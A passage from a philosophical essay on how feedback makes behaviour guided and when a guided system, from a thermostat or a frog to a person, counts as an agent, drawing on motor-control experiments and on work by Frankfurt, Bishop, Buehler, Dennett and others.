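Their ignorance may also be less complete than the experiment suggests. Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations*, had 31 people use a joystick to move a cursor straight to a target in two-second movements. On 79 per cent of trials the computer rotated the cursor's path, by about 20° on average, and participants said afterwards whether it had. They detected 67 per cent of the rotations, and the cursor reached the target whether they detected them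 or not. The joystick's movements lagged behind the cursor's by about half a second, which leaves time for several corrections in two seconds.

When participants missed a rotation, they were less confident that there had been none the further the cursor had strayed. So they were monitoring the error to some extent, even while denying that the computer had caused it. They also caught more rotations than the sight of the cursor could explain. Someone who judged only by the cursor's largest error, with the same rate of false alarms, would have caught 42 per cent of them. The remaining information may have come from feeling in the hand or from the commands that moved it.

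People miss larger rotations in some tasks than in others. *Misdirected attentional focus in functional tremor* puts the largest rotation that healthy people miss at about 14°. Pereira and colleagues used a larger angle, and their participants were looking for it. These differences don't affect the finding that matters for the four-part model, since the corrections occurred with or without awareness.

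### Accurate movement without sensory feedback

A saccade normally lasts less than a tenth of a second, but it takes about twice that long to begin after a new target appears. Researchers call such movements ballistic because, once started, they run their course like a thrown dart. By the definition used here, sensory feedback does not guide an individual saccade. But the small saccade that follows makes up for the first one's shortfall, so the longer process of bringing the eyes onto a target can pass all four checks even though the individual saccades do not.

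A movement may also lack feedback because the person has no feeling in the limb. In 1917 the psychologist Karl Lashley described a patient who had no feeling in one leg but could still move it accurately, so signals from the limb are not necessary for every accurate movement.

A man known as IW lost his sense of limb position below the neck at 19 because of nerve damage, and over several years he taught himself to move by watching his body. In *Control of wrist movement in deafferented man*, Miall, Haggard and Cole (2017) hid his wrist from him and slowly turned it to a random starting angle, which he could not feel. They then asked him to point it at a light 25° to one side of centre. His average error was 5.14°, close to the 4.8° that other researchers had reported for people with normal feeling in a very similar task.

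In the recordings, he often moved first towards a central position and then out to the target. The next day, Miall and colleagues told him to move straight to the target in a single movement. His average error rose to 8.58°, and his errors were nearly three times as variable. He had probably been accurate before because going through the centre meant he didn't need to know his starting angle.

Later experiments tested this with a simple relation:

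final error = s × starting error.

If a person commands a movement of a fixed size, any error in the starting position remains at the end, and s is 1. If the command sets a final position instead, the starting error disappears, and s is 0. IW seemed able to reach three wrist positions (bent, extended and central) fairly well from any starting point. At other angles, his errors were more like those of someone commanding a movement of a fixed size.

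Muscles are springy, and a particular balance of tension between opposing muscles holds a joint at a particular angle, so a command can set a limb's final position without feedback. Polit and Bizzi found that monkeys with no feeling in a limb reached the right position even after a push moved the arm off course. If springy muscles explain this, as they argued, the arm returned for the same sort of reason a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl. The explanation is still disputed, and another group that tested two people without limb sensation reached the opposite conclusion.

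Lashley's patient shows that some accurate movement is possible without sensory feedback, but losing feedback can severely impair movement. Monkeys that lose feeling in one forelimb stop using it, according to *The functional significance of cortical reorganization*. If researchers train the numb limb, or restrain the good one for about a week, the monkeys use the numb limb again and can even grip things between thumb and forefinger. But they remain clumsy, because they cannot feel their errors and correct them.

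### Predicting the result before the senses report it

Signals from the body take time to reach the brain, so a controller that waited for them would always be correcting an old error. According to a widely held theory of movement, the brain gets information sooner by predicting the effects of its own commands. When it sends a command to the muscles, it keeps a copy, known as an efference copy. A process called a forward model uses this copy to estimate what the command will do to the body. The brain can compare the estimate with the desired result and adjust the movement before sensory feedback arrives. Once the feedback does arrive, the brain can use any difference from the estimate to correct both the movement and the model.

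Whether such an estimate counts as status feedback depends on what keeps it accurate. A heating controller with no sensor in the room might estimate the room's temperature from the temperature outside and a record of when the heater has run. It would fail in a draught, as the timer with an outdoor thermometer did, because the room would cool well below its setting while the estimated temperature stayed between the usual limits. The estimate depends on the controller's earlier output, as status feedback should, but it contains no information about the draught.

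If the controller is given a sensor whose readings are 15 minutes old, it can start from the old reading and calculate only what has changed since. With the heater on and 5 °C outside, a reading of 20.13 °C means the room has just reached 20.5 °C. At −5 °C outside, a reading of 20.39 °C means the same. The controller can therefore stop the heater at the right moment in both kinds of weather, which the anticipator wire could not do. The draught now makes the estimate wrong by only about 0.2 °C, because the calculation covers only 15 minutes.

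Prediction by itself is open-loop control, however sophisticated the model. It satisfies the feedback condition when it starts from real readings and is corrected by new ones, and it then makes a slow signal more useful. Prediction alone could not have tracked IW's wrist when the experimenter turned it, because IW's brain had sent no command and a forward model therefore had no copy of one from which to work out the new angle.

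### Ehring and Adams on kinds of feedback

The distinction between a copied command and a report from the senses also matters in the philosophical debate. Douglas Ehring criticised feedback accounts of goal-directed behaviour, and Fred Adams replied in a 1986 paper, "Feedback about Feedback". His reply depends partly on the fact that "feedback" covers several things. Adams and Mele cite that paper when they warn that people who overlook the different forms misunderstand what feedback models can explain. They classify the copy of a command as positive, open-loop feedback, whereas signals from the moving body can provide negative, closed-loop feedback, which corrects errors.

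When a person deliberately glances at a clock, the eye movement, or saccade, is ballistic, meaning that it is too fast for the senses to correct. An account that required negative feedback during every goal-directed movement would have to deny that the saccade was aimed at the clock. A defender can accept that a copy of the command accompanies the saccade and look for negative feedback in the longer act of reading the time. But the copy should not count as feedback for the saccade itself, because it is the same whether or not the eyes land where they should.

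Adams and Mele make the same point against John Searle, who held that an intention present during an action causes the bodily movement. They object that nothing in Searle's theory serves as negative feedback, so it faces the old complaint that a person can't control purely ballistic movements. In their own model, perception serves as the feedback.

### What "over time" has to allow

The fourth part of the model would be too strict if it required the system to get closer to its goal at every moment. William James, in a passage quoted in *Adapted Behavior as the Control of Perception*, imagined a frog at the bottom of a jar of water. When it needs to breathe, it swims straight up. If an inverted jar full of water traps it, the frog explores until it finds a way down and around the rim, whereas a bubble would stay pressed against the roof. If the rim is 15 cm below the roof, the frog has to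 move 15 cm further from the air before it can get closer.

An observer who picks the measure of the gap after seeing the frog's route can make almost any route look like progress, so it is safer to choose the measure first and judge the outcome over several trials. One could say the gap was shrinking all along, for example, by measuring the distance the frog still had to swim instead of its depth. That is reasonable if the frog is following a known route.

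Feedback can guide a search as a whole even if each step is close to random. While the frog is exploring, it may have no information about where the rim is, and its individual turns do not depend on the error in any useful way. But whether it keeps exploring does depend on the error, since it searches while it lacks air and stops when it reaches the surface.

To pass the fourth check, the correction must leave the gap smaller than it would otherwise have been, as the weak heater did on the coldest night. It isn't enough that the gap eventually closes. Suppose someone sings for rain in every dry spell and stops when it rains. The singer has a represented goal and can see the sky, and the singing depends on the difference between the two. Every spell of singing ends in rain, but the singing fails the check because the rain would have come just as soon without it.

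Nothing a frog does in a sealed jar brings it closer to air, just as a thermostat cannot warm a house without gas. The frog's exploring still tends to close the gap, because in an ordinary jar it leads to air. Singing, by contrast, does not bring rain under any ordinary conditions.

How a system stops can also be informative when it never succeeds. Barandiaran and Rama require goal-directed behaviour to end in a way that makes sense given the goal, but they don't require success. A system may persist because the goal is still unmet, or it may abandon the attempt coherently. Chemists looking for an element that does not exist might give up when they learn that it cannot exist, or when their funding runs out. Giving up for the first reason shows that information about the goal was still affecting what they did, even though no experiment had brought them closer to finding the element.

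## Deciding whether the agent or only a part of it does the guiding

When someone walks out of a dark cinema into sunlight, their pupils narrow. Halving a pupil's diameter cuts the light entering it to a quarter. That light falls on the retina, whose signals control the pupil, so the process has status feedback and corrects in the right direction. Raising a hand to shade their eyes also reduces the glare with the help of feedback, but it is something the person does, whereas the narrowing of their pupils is not. Both processes can pass the checks for feedback and correction, so something else must distinguish them.

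In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt asks both what guided behaviour is and when the guidance belongs to the agent. He attributes the guidance of the pupil of the eye, for example, to "some local process going on within the agent's body" rather than to the agent.

### What Frankfurt meant by guidance

In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) defends an account of action based on Frankfurt's definition of purposive behaviour. Behaviour is purposive when it adjusts to compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with it, and when whatever explains the interference does not also explain the adjustments. Suppose a swirling wind blows a drifting boat off course and then blows it back. The wind explains both movements, so the boat's return is luck. If a helmsman turns the rudder to bring the boat back, the wind's causes don't explain the correction, because an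 independent mechanism was ready to make it.

Frankfurt added that we do not normally guide this mechanism. When we act, its activity is our guidance of our behaviour. A person reaching for a cup does not also have to steer the brain processes that keep the hand on course, because the working of those processes is the person's steering. This avoids an endless series of guiders, but it doesn't explain why the processes that steer a hand count as the person's guidance when those that narrow a pupil do not. Aguilar finds Frankfurt notably vague about how an agent's guidance comes about in the natural world.

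Frankfurt did not think an agent needs conscious thought to guide its movements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002) describes his example of a spider walking across a table. The spider directly controls its legs, and their movements have a purpose for the spider, though presumably it has not weighed up its options. In *Guidance of Visual Attention*, Buehler contrasts a jumping spider that guides its legs as it walks towards its prey with one whose legs contract, without its guidance, because it has touched something toxic.

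The complexity of the behaviour cannot settle the matter either. In anarchic hand syndrome, a neurological condition that Aguilar mentions, a person's hand apparently guides complex actions that the person disowns. These actions are far more complex than anything the pupil of an eye can do, but the guidance still seems to belong to a part of the person.

### The charge against causal theories

Frankfurt was criticizing the causal theory of action, whose classic version Donald Davidson published in 1963. On this theory, a movement is an action because of what caused it. When a woman flips a light switch, for example, the movement of her hand is an action because it was caused by her desire to light the room and her belief that flipping the switch would do so.

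Frankfurt objected that the theory defines action by what happens before the movement rather than during it. Under the theory, the movement would still be an action even if the desire and belief vanished as soon as the hand started to move. But people are "in touch with" the movements of their bodies for as long as they are acting. The theory also seems to give a strange account of how people know that they are acting. The woman would have to work it out from how her hand's movement was caused, when she could simply be aware of what she was doing.

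The feedback theorist replies that a cause can continue after its effect begins. A thermostat setting affects the boiler all night after someone chooses it, whereas a person who lights a fuse has no further influence on how it burns. In the theory that Adams and Mele defend, an intention is like the thermostat setting. When someone shades their eyes, the intention supplies the goal, while perception tracks where the hand is, which makes corrections possible. The intention also starts the arm moving, sustains the movement, and lasts as long as the guiding and monitoring do.

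Cause and effect now overlap, so the objection that the cause may be over when the action starts no longer applies. Strictly, the intention on this view guides and sustains the bodily movement involved in the action. Aguilar adds that a lasting intention would explain how people can interrupt an action and resume it. For example, someone shading their eyes might lower their hand to wave to a friend and then go back to shading them.

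In his 1989 book *Natural Agency*, John Bishop described a mechanism by which an intention could sustain a movement. He knew that "sustained causation" might sound like a mysterious extra kind of causation. He answered that when a person forms a basic intention, such as the intention to raise an arm, the motor system sets up a temporary servosystem whose function is to produce or maintain that movement. The motor system can form a different servosystem for each type of basic action. Inside the servosystem, one ordinary event causes the next, as in a thermostat, and the intention sustains the movement by playing the right role in the feedback loop.

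### The driver who never brakes

In one of Frankfurt's examples, guidance seems to need no sustaining cause. Gravity carries a car downhill, and the driver, satisfied with its speed and direction, never touches the controls. Frankfurt held that the driver still guides the car, because the driver is prepared to intervene and could do so more or less effectively.

Alfred Mele replied in 1997 that this case needs a mental cause after all. The driver, whom he called Al, could not be satisfied with how the car was moving unless he had some desire or intention about its movement. We would also naturally say that Al is coasting because he wants to, and that he would not have coasted if he had not wanted, intended or decided to.

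Di Nucci answers that Mele has shown only that Al could have such an intention, whereas the causal theory requires that he actually have it. Perhaps Al intends only to get home, and he leaves the car alone because coasting doesn't interfere with that. Al then doesn't intend *not* to coast, but the lack of an intention is not a mental state, so it can't be the mental cause the theory requires.

Di Nucci also uses an argument by Carolina Sartorio about omissions. A bystander sees a child drowning and fails to jump in. Sartorio argues that the bystander fails to jump in because they did not form an intention to do so, and not because they formed an intention to stay on the bank. Al's failure to brake may have the same kind of explanation.

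The four-part model suggests that Mele and Di Nucci are each partly right. In a room that is warm enough, the boiler is off whether the thermostat is working or its wire has come loose. But if someone opens a window and the room cools, only a working thermostat will turn the boiler on. Similarly, the car might follow the same path whether Al is awake or asleep, until a sheep walks into the road. If he is awake, he can compare what he sees with some standard of what is too fast or too far to the left. Mele is right that being satisfied presupposes such a standard, though it need not mention coasting, as Di Nucci argues. An intention to get home doesn't specify how fast is too fast for the next bend, so Al also needs more specific goals, even if he never thinks about them.

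Readiness to intervene does not make a movement one's own action. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal may watch a learner for an hour without needing to use it. The instructor is ready and able to intervene, so by Frankfurt's standard the car is under the instructor's guidance. But the movement of the learner's foot on the accelerator is the learner's action.

Even active guidance may not be enough to make a movement the agent's action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who uses her right arm to push her paralysed left arm along a certain path. She guides both arms throughout, but only the right arm's movement is her action. The left arm's movement is an effect of it. Mele suggested that, in an action, the intention must govern the movement directly, without going through another action. But an ordinary arm movement comes from muscle contractions,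 and on some theories these are actions too, so it is hard to say what "directly" means.

### The nervous waiter

In cases of causal deviance, an intention causes the intended movement, but in a way that keeps the movement from being the agent's action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a waiter who intends to startle his boss by knocking over a stack of glasses. The thought of alarming such an irritable man unsettles the waiter so badly that he staggers into the stack and knocks it over. His intention causes what he intended, but he does not knock the glasses over intentionally.

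A feedback condition explains why, as it did for the man whose nerves made him drop a vase. Suppose a colleague slides the glasses half a metre to the left just as the waiter's body starts to move. If the waiter were knocking them over deliberately, his arm would follow them. When he staggers, he keeps going in the direction he was already falling, because his movement doesn't depend on any comparison between what he intended and what is happening.

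The condition has to mention that comparison. The waiter's stagger involves plenty of feedback, because his sense of balance detects the fall and his muscles work to correct it, but those corrections serve the goal of staying upright. If the theory required only that some feedback loop be active in the body, it would wrongly count the stagger as guided.

Other remedies work less well. Markus Schlosser proposed that the intention must cause the movement because of the intention's content, and that nervousness breaks this link because it has no content. He was discussing a similar example from Davidson, in which a climber wants to be rid of the man on the other end of the rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his hold. Di Nucci replies that the content of the climber's intention does help explain what happened, since an intention to have a drink after the climb would not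 have made him nervous.

One could instead require events to follow the agent's plan. In another of Davidson's examples, a gunman shoots at an enemy and misses, but the noise starts a stampede of wild pigs that tramples the enemy to death. If the gunman planned to kill with a bullet to the chest, we could say that this was not the killing he intended. Di Nucci then imagines a bullet that hits the chest. A bulletproof vest stops it, but the victim falls on a knife and dies. A more detailed plan would exclude that case too, but no amount of detail is enough. An invisible superhero might catch a stray bullet and guide it along exactly the path the gunman had planned. The gunman would not have controlled the shot, even though everything matched his plan.

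The pig stampede is also a problem for the feedback theory. Feedback may have controlled the gunman's arm and trigger finger perfectly, so requiring feedback control of bodily movement doesn't exclude the stampede. Requiring feedback all the way to the death would exclude it, but would also exclude an ordinary accurate shot, since nobody can correct a bullet after it leaves the gun. Feedback can explain why the waiter's stagger wasn't his action, but it can't by itself explain which consequences of a controlled movement a person brings about intentionally.

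### Two people and one arm

Besides feedback, Bishop's account requires that the movement be sensitive to what the intention specifies, so that a different intention would have produced a correspondingly different movement. The waiter fails this test too, because he might have staggered in the same way if he had intended to knock over only the top glass.

Christopher Peacocke devised a harder case in 1979. A neurophysiologist reads a patient's intention from the patient's brain and stimulates the nerves to the patient's muscles so that the body moves exactly as intended. If the patient had intended a different movement, the neurophysiologist would have produced that one instead. The movement is perfectly sensitive to the intention, but Peacocke thought it was not the patient's action, because a person must originate their own actions.

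*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* compares this with an example of Bishop's. An assistant holds together two wires that bridge a gap in a patient's nerves, so the patient's signals pass through the wires and the arm moves. Here too the movement depends on what another person intentionally does, but it is hard to deny that the patient moved the arm. Peacocke wanted to exclude any causal chain that runs through another person's intentions. That would rule out the neurophysiologist case, but it seems arbitrary for a theory that allows causal chains to run through wires and nerves.

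Bishop distinguished the two cases by where the feedback goes. When the assistant holds the wires, information about the arm's position returns to the patient's brain. In the neurophysiologist's procedure, it goes to the neurophysiologist. Bishop therefore added a condition to his definition of a basic intentional action that any feedback signal must return to the agent's "central mental processes if to anyone's".

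*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* raises two problems for this condition. First, the neurophysiologist could pass the information on to the patient, so both brains would receive it. If a second person can carry signals from brain to arm, as Bishop allows, it is unclear why they couldn't also carry signals back. Second, the feedback could be false. Mirrors and faked images might show the patient an arm that isn't theirs, and the patient's attempts to control it might accidentally produce the right movement of the real arm. The signal would still go to the correct brain. Bishop could require the signal to come from the movement itself, but then he would have to explain when a signal carries information about its source, which philosophers have long found difficult.

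It would be better to ask whose corrections the arm depends on. Suppose someone nudges the arm off course. If the neurophysiologist notices and brings it back, the neurophysiologist is guiding it, even if the patient receives a full report. If the neurophysiologist only delivers the patient's own corrections to the nerves, the neurophysiologist's role is much like the assistant's. Sometimes both people may be guiding. Di Nucci accepts this in the case of a superhero who watches a bullet that is on target and is ready to redirect it but doesn't need to.

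This test distinguishes one person from another, but not a person from their parts. A correction that comes from the patient's brain might still be the patient's only in the way that the narrowing of a pupil is.

### What receives the feedback

Aguilar's main objection to Bishop starts from this gap. Something has to receive the feedback, process it and send back a correction. An intention is a single mental state, and a single state could not plausibly do all this.

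If the servosystem does the guiding, one can ask which part of it handles the incoming information. If a receiving part does, the same question arises about how that part works, and a regress threatens. Aguilar also thinks that in most guided actions the agent would have to guide the servosystem, so the servosystem could not be the source of control.

Bishop also appeals to the agent's central mental processes, but he does not say what they are or how they make sure that the action matches the plan. Aguilar sees some irony in this, because Bishop wanted to explain agency without "agent causation", the idea that an agent causes things in a way that cannot be analysed further, and an unexplained central controller looks much like such an agent. Aguilar doubts that spreading the work across many components would help, because we would still need to know where the control was located.

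The regress can stop because processing feedback can be very simple, as it is in the bimetal thermostat. A beam balance subtracts one weight from another by tilting. No part of the balance has to read the weights, and if the tilt opens a valve, no part has to read the tilt. Similarly, suppose an intention specifies that the hand should be 30 cm above the table, and the senses register it at 22 cm. A comparator that subtracts one from the other gives an error of 8 cm. The muscles can then raise the hand in proportion to the error, and nothing has to oversee the process. The regress would continue only if some part had to do the same job as the whole, and subtraction is much simpler than that job.

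Unlike an agent, a comparator doesn't choose the goal, pick out the relevant signals, or give up when continuing is pointless. Perhaps these abilities also divide into simpler ones, but nobody has yet shown this in full.

A comparator that simply subtracts one value from another stops the regress and helps to explain what guided behaviour is, but it does not show whether the agent or only a part of it does the guiding. The mechanism that compares light levels to control the pupil could be just as simple as the one that compares positions to control the hand.

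Aguilar has another objection, about how precise the intention is. If it is vague enough to allow every adjustment a person might make, it doesn't seem to identify the precise movement they are guiding. If it is very precise, any adjustment would depart from it. The four-part model can handle this fairly well, because a goal can be precise about one variable and leave the others open. The subjects in Powers's tracking experiments, for example, had a precise goal for the cursor but not for the handle. Even a dancer, whose goal includes the exact path of an arm, can leave open how hard each muscle has to pull.

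### Executive control of attention

Buehler has tried to identify the central processes that Bishop left unexplained. In a 2022 paper, *Agential capacities*, he points out that hormone systems and thermostats also have feedback mechanisms, so the causal theorist has to say what makes such a mechanism the individual's own guidance. His answer is the executive system, which psychologists describe as controlling other systems in the mind. It switches between tasks, keeps relevant information active in memory, directs processing resources where a task needs them, and suppresses distractions.

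Buehler's main evidence concerns visual attention. People can direct it, but things they see can also capture it. A birdwatcher shifts her attention from tree to tree in search of a robin. If a bright light flashes, her attention jumps to it whether she wants it to or not. According to the psychological theories that Buehler draws on, the brain gives each location in view a priority value, and attention moves to the location with the highest value. One system raises the priority of conspicuous things and can shift attention within 120 milliseconds, largely regardless of the person's goals. Another takes about 300 milliseconds and serves the person's goals and intentions.

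Buehler argues that people don't always guide their attention when the slower system moves it, because that system includes influences that get in their way. After someone has searched repeatedly for green diamonds, these shapes still draw their attention when they are trying to find a red circle. Their eyes may even start on a path that bends towards the distraction before something suppresses its influence. These after-effects interfere with the search, so they can't be the person's guidance of it.

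Buehler finds that executive control fits better, and cites experiments on its separate functions:

- Olivers and Eimer had people memorise a colour and then do both a visual search and a memory test. The colour drew their attention during the search. This effect was twice as large when they could not predict which task would come first, apparently because they had to keep both goals active.
- Walther and Fei-Fei had people switch between searching a display and reporting the colour of its frame. Performance on the second task suffered only when they had less than 200 milliseconds to switch.
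- Oh and Kim found that people searched more slowly while they were remembering the locations of four squares.
- Lavie and colleagues found that people's attention went to distractors more often while they were doing sums or making up random numbers.

These results show that visual search draws on executive resources. They don't by themselves show that executive control is the person's guidance, since search also depends on light, which isn't guidance. Buehler's argument therefore depends on a difference between light and executive control. Both kinds of attention shift require light, but executive control is present when the birdwatcher searches and absent when the flash captures her attention.

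If Buehler is right, the proposal also sorts the earlier examples sensibly. Executive control sets and maintains the goal of shading one's eyes, even though lower-level processes make many of the detailed corrections without the person's awareness. The pupil is not under executive control, and neither were the waiter's legs when he staggered. But Buehler has argued for the proposal in detail only for visual attention, though he thinks it can probably be extended to bodily movement.

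One commentator on *Guidance of Visual Attention* worried that we may not understand the central executive any better than we understand guidance. Buehler can reply that psychologists measure switching, memory and suppression with separate tasks, which no one can do for Bishop's central processes. The worry is still partly justified. In *Agential capacities*, the executive system includes mechanisms that determine which information is relevant to a task and which stimuli count as distractions. These are among the abilities a simple comparator lacks, and saying that a mechanism provides them doesn't explain how. Aguilar's question is still unanswered, but there has been progress because it now applies to a few specific functions instead of a whole central controller.

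Buehler holds that the executive system "actually constitutes" the human capacity to guide attention, meaning that its parts and their interactions explain how people in fact have this capacity. He doesn't claim that every possible creature would need such a system to guide what it does.

This matters for Frankfurt's spider, because nobody knows whether spiders have an executive system. For such animals, Buehler conjectures that an individual guides a process when central structures that coordinate its parts control that process. These structures need not be psychological, and he thinks even the membrane of a single-celled organism might qualify. On this view, the spider guides its legs as it walks towards its prey because some central structure coordinates them with what it sees. When its legs contract at the touch of a toxic substance, the spider would not be guiding them only if no such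 structure controlled the contraction, and biologists could investigate whether one does.

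## Deciding whether a guided system is an agent

A working thermostat satisfies all four parts of the model if any state that specifies a goal counts as representing it. Then either people are wrong not to call the thermostat an agent, or agency requires more than guidance.

Many philosophers would say that an agent must have intentions. On the standard conception, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains, an agent is a being that can act intentionally. On the causal theory of action, acting intentionally takes desires, beliefs and intentions. This rules out the thermostat, but it may also rule out Frankfurt's spider, since nobody knows whether spiders have beliefs. Perhaps the theory describes only one kind of agency, and there are simpler kinds. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers who start from intentional action find it difficult to give a positive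 account of these simpler kinds. Those who have tried disagree about whether the thermostat is an agent.

### Agency in degrees

One answer is that the thermostat is an agent, but barely. A person has thousands of goals, many ways to reach each of them, and the ability to cope with many kinds of disturbance, while a thermostat has one goal, one way to reach it, and no way to compensate for an open window on a very cold night. These seem to be differences of degree, so any line between the two might be arbitrary. The newsletter essay *feedback is all you need* credits the thermostat with "very limited agency" because it seeks a goal but cannot change it, and adds that the thermostat and its user together form a larger loop that can change the goal.

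In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) object that tests of this kind count too many things as agents, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. The four-part model already excludes the flame and the hurricane, because nothing in either specifies a goal. A toilet cistern is harder to exclude. Flushing lowers a float, which opens a valve, and water flows in until the float rises far enough to close it. A screw on the float's arm sets the water level. The cistern passes for the same reasons as the thermostat, so on this view it is an agent. Any mechanism in the body that passes would be an agent too, and a person might contain hundreds of them.

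Someone who thinks agency comes in degrees can accept all this and say that a cistern has a tiny amount of it. That is consistent, but "minimal agent" then just means "guided system", and we learn nothing new about the cistern by calling it an agent.

Someone who thinks agency comes in degrees can still deny that a thermostat is an agent, because the scale can start above the thermostat. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, treats agency as a matter of degree, but only among systems that have all of five elements: perception, intent, constraint, feedback, and an assessment of what matters in the situation. A thermostat has a reading, a setting and feedback, but it never has to assess whether warming the room matters more than something else, so it seems to fall short. Ferreira requires more than feedback because feedback explains how a system regulates its behaviour once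 a target is active, but not how one of several possible targets comes to matter.

### Agency as a matter of description

Daniel Dennett counts a system as an agent with beliefs and desires if attributing them to it reliably predicts what it does. He calls predicting behaviour this way, by treating the system as a rational agent, taking the intentional stance. Someone who takes the physical stance instead predicts the system's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics.

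*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so it is easier to use Newton's laws. For a program that plays the board game Go, a mechanical description of its network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and lets us predict a good deal. The thermostat is a borderline case. We can describe it as a device ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or as an agent ("make sure the temperature is close to the setting"), and the two descriptions are about equally simple.

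Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a probability. A device description says directly what output follows each input. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system chooses its outputs to achieve it, perhaps with some mistakes. Let D be the probability that all the device descriptions together give to the observed behaviour, and G the same for the agent descriptions. If the two kinds of description start with even odds, then

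probability that the system is an agent = G / (G + D).

Simpler descriptions can count for more. One option is to give a description n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. If an agent description and a device description both predict a thermostat perfectly and are equally long, the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 50 per cent. If the same dial is connected to a furnace, an air conditioner and motorised vents, the device description needs extra rules for indoor and outdoor temperatures, while the goal stays the same. If the device description ends up 10 bits longer than the agent description, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of an agent.

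The test case is a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. It can be described as a device following a rule that determines its next move from its last move and whatever is in front of it. There are about 280 trillion such rules. The triangle can also be described as an agent that heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes a wrong move.

Suppose the triangle moves ten cells in a straight line across empty floor towards the red balloon, with the other balloons behind it. Their formulas give

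G ≈ 1/4 × 1/11 ≈ 0.023

D = 6 / (11 × 12 × 13) ≈ 0.0035

and so a probability of about 87 per cent that the triangle is an agent. In the first line, 1/4 is the chance that red is the goal, and 1/11 is the chance of ten correct moves in a row if every error rate is equally likely. The second line is the chance that an unknown device would make the same move ten times in the same situation. If the triangle instead makes one lap along the walls of a room 11 cells square, the device descriptions win by a factor of more than a trillion. The lap takes the triangle away from each balloon as often as towards it, and eight simple rules predict every move.

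A puck sliding over ice in the same straight line towards the red balloon would also get 87 per cent, which is a weakness of the method. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise a similar objection in *Discovering Agents*. Because the method considers only what a system actually does, it may count something as an agent when its behaviour suits a goal by accident, such as a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. They also point out that a single choice between left and right already has the shortest possible description, so naming a goal can't shorten it.

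Orseau and colleagues have a fairly good answer about the rock, since "it stays where it is" is shorter than any description that mentions water. They could also say that the puck will slide past the balloon, which will show that the balloon was not its goal. But this works only if someone keeps watching, and some accidents never produce such evidence.

Another objection is that whether something is an agent should not depend on the observer. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that their probability is subjective, and the verdict can depend on what the observer penalises. If the observer ignores computing time, anyone can redescribe an agent as a device by accepting a fixed penalty for adding a program that works out what the goal requires. If the observer penalises devices for slow computation but does not penalise agents for planning, almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and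 colleagues suggest offsetting this by penalising goals more heavily.

The worry is sharper for people, because a being that could predict every human movement from physics would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to humans, yet they would still be agents. Dennett replied in a 1981 essay that such a being would miss patterns that are really there. It could predict each movement of someone ordering shares by telephone, yet fail to see that an email would have had the same result. This is a good reply for people, but it gives little support to calling a thermostat an agent. A thermostat that controls only a furnace has so few ways to warm a room that someone who knows its wiring misses almost nothing by leaving out the goal.

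### Adapting to a changed world

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

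Their worked example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise it is on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it heads left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenters put the cheese on the right only a tenth of the time. The two chances swap, so a mouse that wants cheese should start to head left. It should also head left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four, because it would then usually land on the right. The mouse has to be able to find out about the change, for instance over many trials. A surprise on a single trial tests nothing, since even a very clever mouse could not have allowed for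 it.

An existing thermostat fails this test. Suppose someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. In the room from the earlier calculations, the heater would then remove 3 °C per hour instead of adding it, and on a 5 °C day the temperature would fall toward −25 °C while the thermostat kept the heater on. The thermostat would not change its behavior, however often this happened. But if its designers had known about the heater, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, in the same way. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally is not, because it no longer changes once training ends.

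This explains why a thermostat seems both purposeful and stupid, but including the designers lets many other things pass the test. A boiler on a timer passes, because an engineer who knew that the boiler cooled the room would not have set it to run on winter mornings. Yet the timer has no feedback and guides nothing. A hammer also passes if its maker would have shaped it differently for different nails. In these cases the test detects the agency of the engineer and the toolmaker rather than that of the objects they made.

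If we leave the designers out, the test may exclude some animals. In the 1940s, the neurobiologist Roger Sperry rotated the eyes of frogs and newts by 180 degrees. When a fly appeared on one side, the frog struck towards the other and never learned to correct this. Relative to what the frog saw, its strikes now had the opposite effect, but its policy stayed the same. So a frog catching flies is in the same position as the thermostat, though most people would say that the frog is an agent. Kenton and colleagues can reply that evolution would have produced a different frog if strikes had always worked that way. They regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. The reply is consistent, but it concerns frogs together with their ancestry, and someone who asks whether a frog is an agent usually means the individual animal.

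The test is also easy to pass. An engineer could add a circuit that checks whether the room is warmer ten minutes after the heater comes on, and swaps the on and off commands if it is colder. This thermostat would recover from the altered heater. It would be a better controller, and Kenton and colleagues could reasonably call it a simple agent, since they say they don't require agency in the strong sense that includes planning or self-awareness. But anyone who refused to call the old thermostat an agent would probably refuse to call this one an agent too.

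### Whose goal it is

Perhaps the thermostat lacks a goal of its own. López-Díaz and Gershenson, following the philosopher Daniel Nicholson, argue that a user or designer assigns a thermostat its function, whereas an organism's parts get their functions from how they help keep the organism going. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde used a similar idea in 2009 to define "minimal agency".

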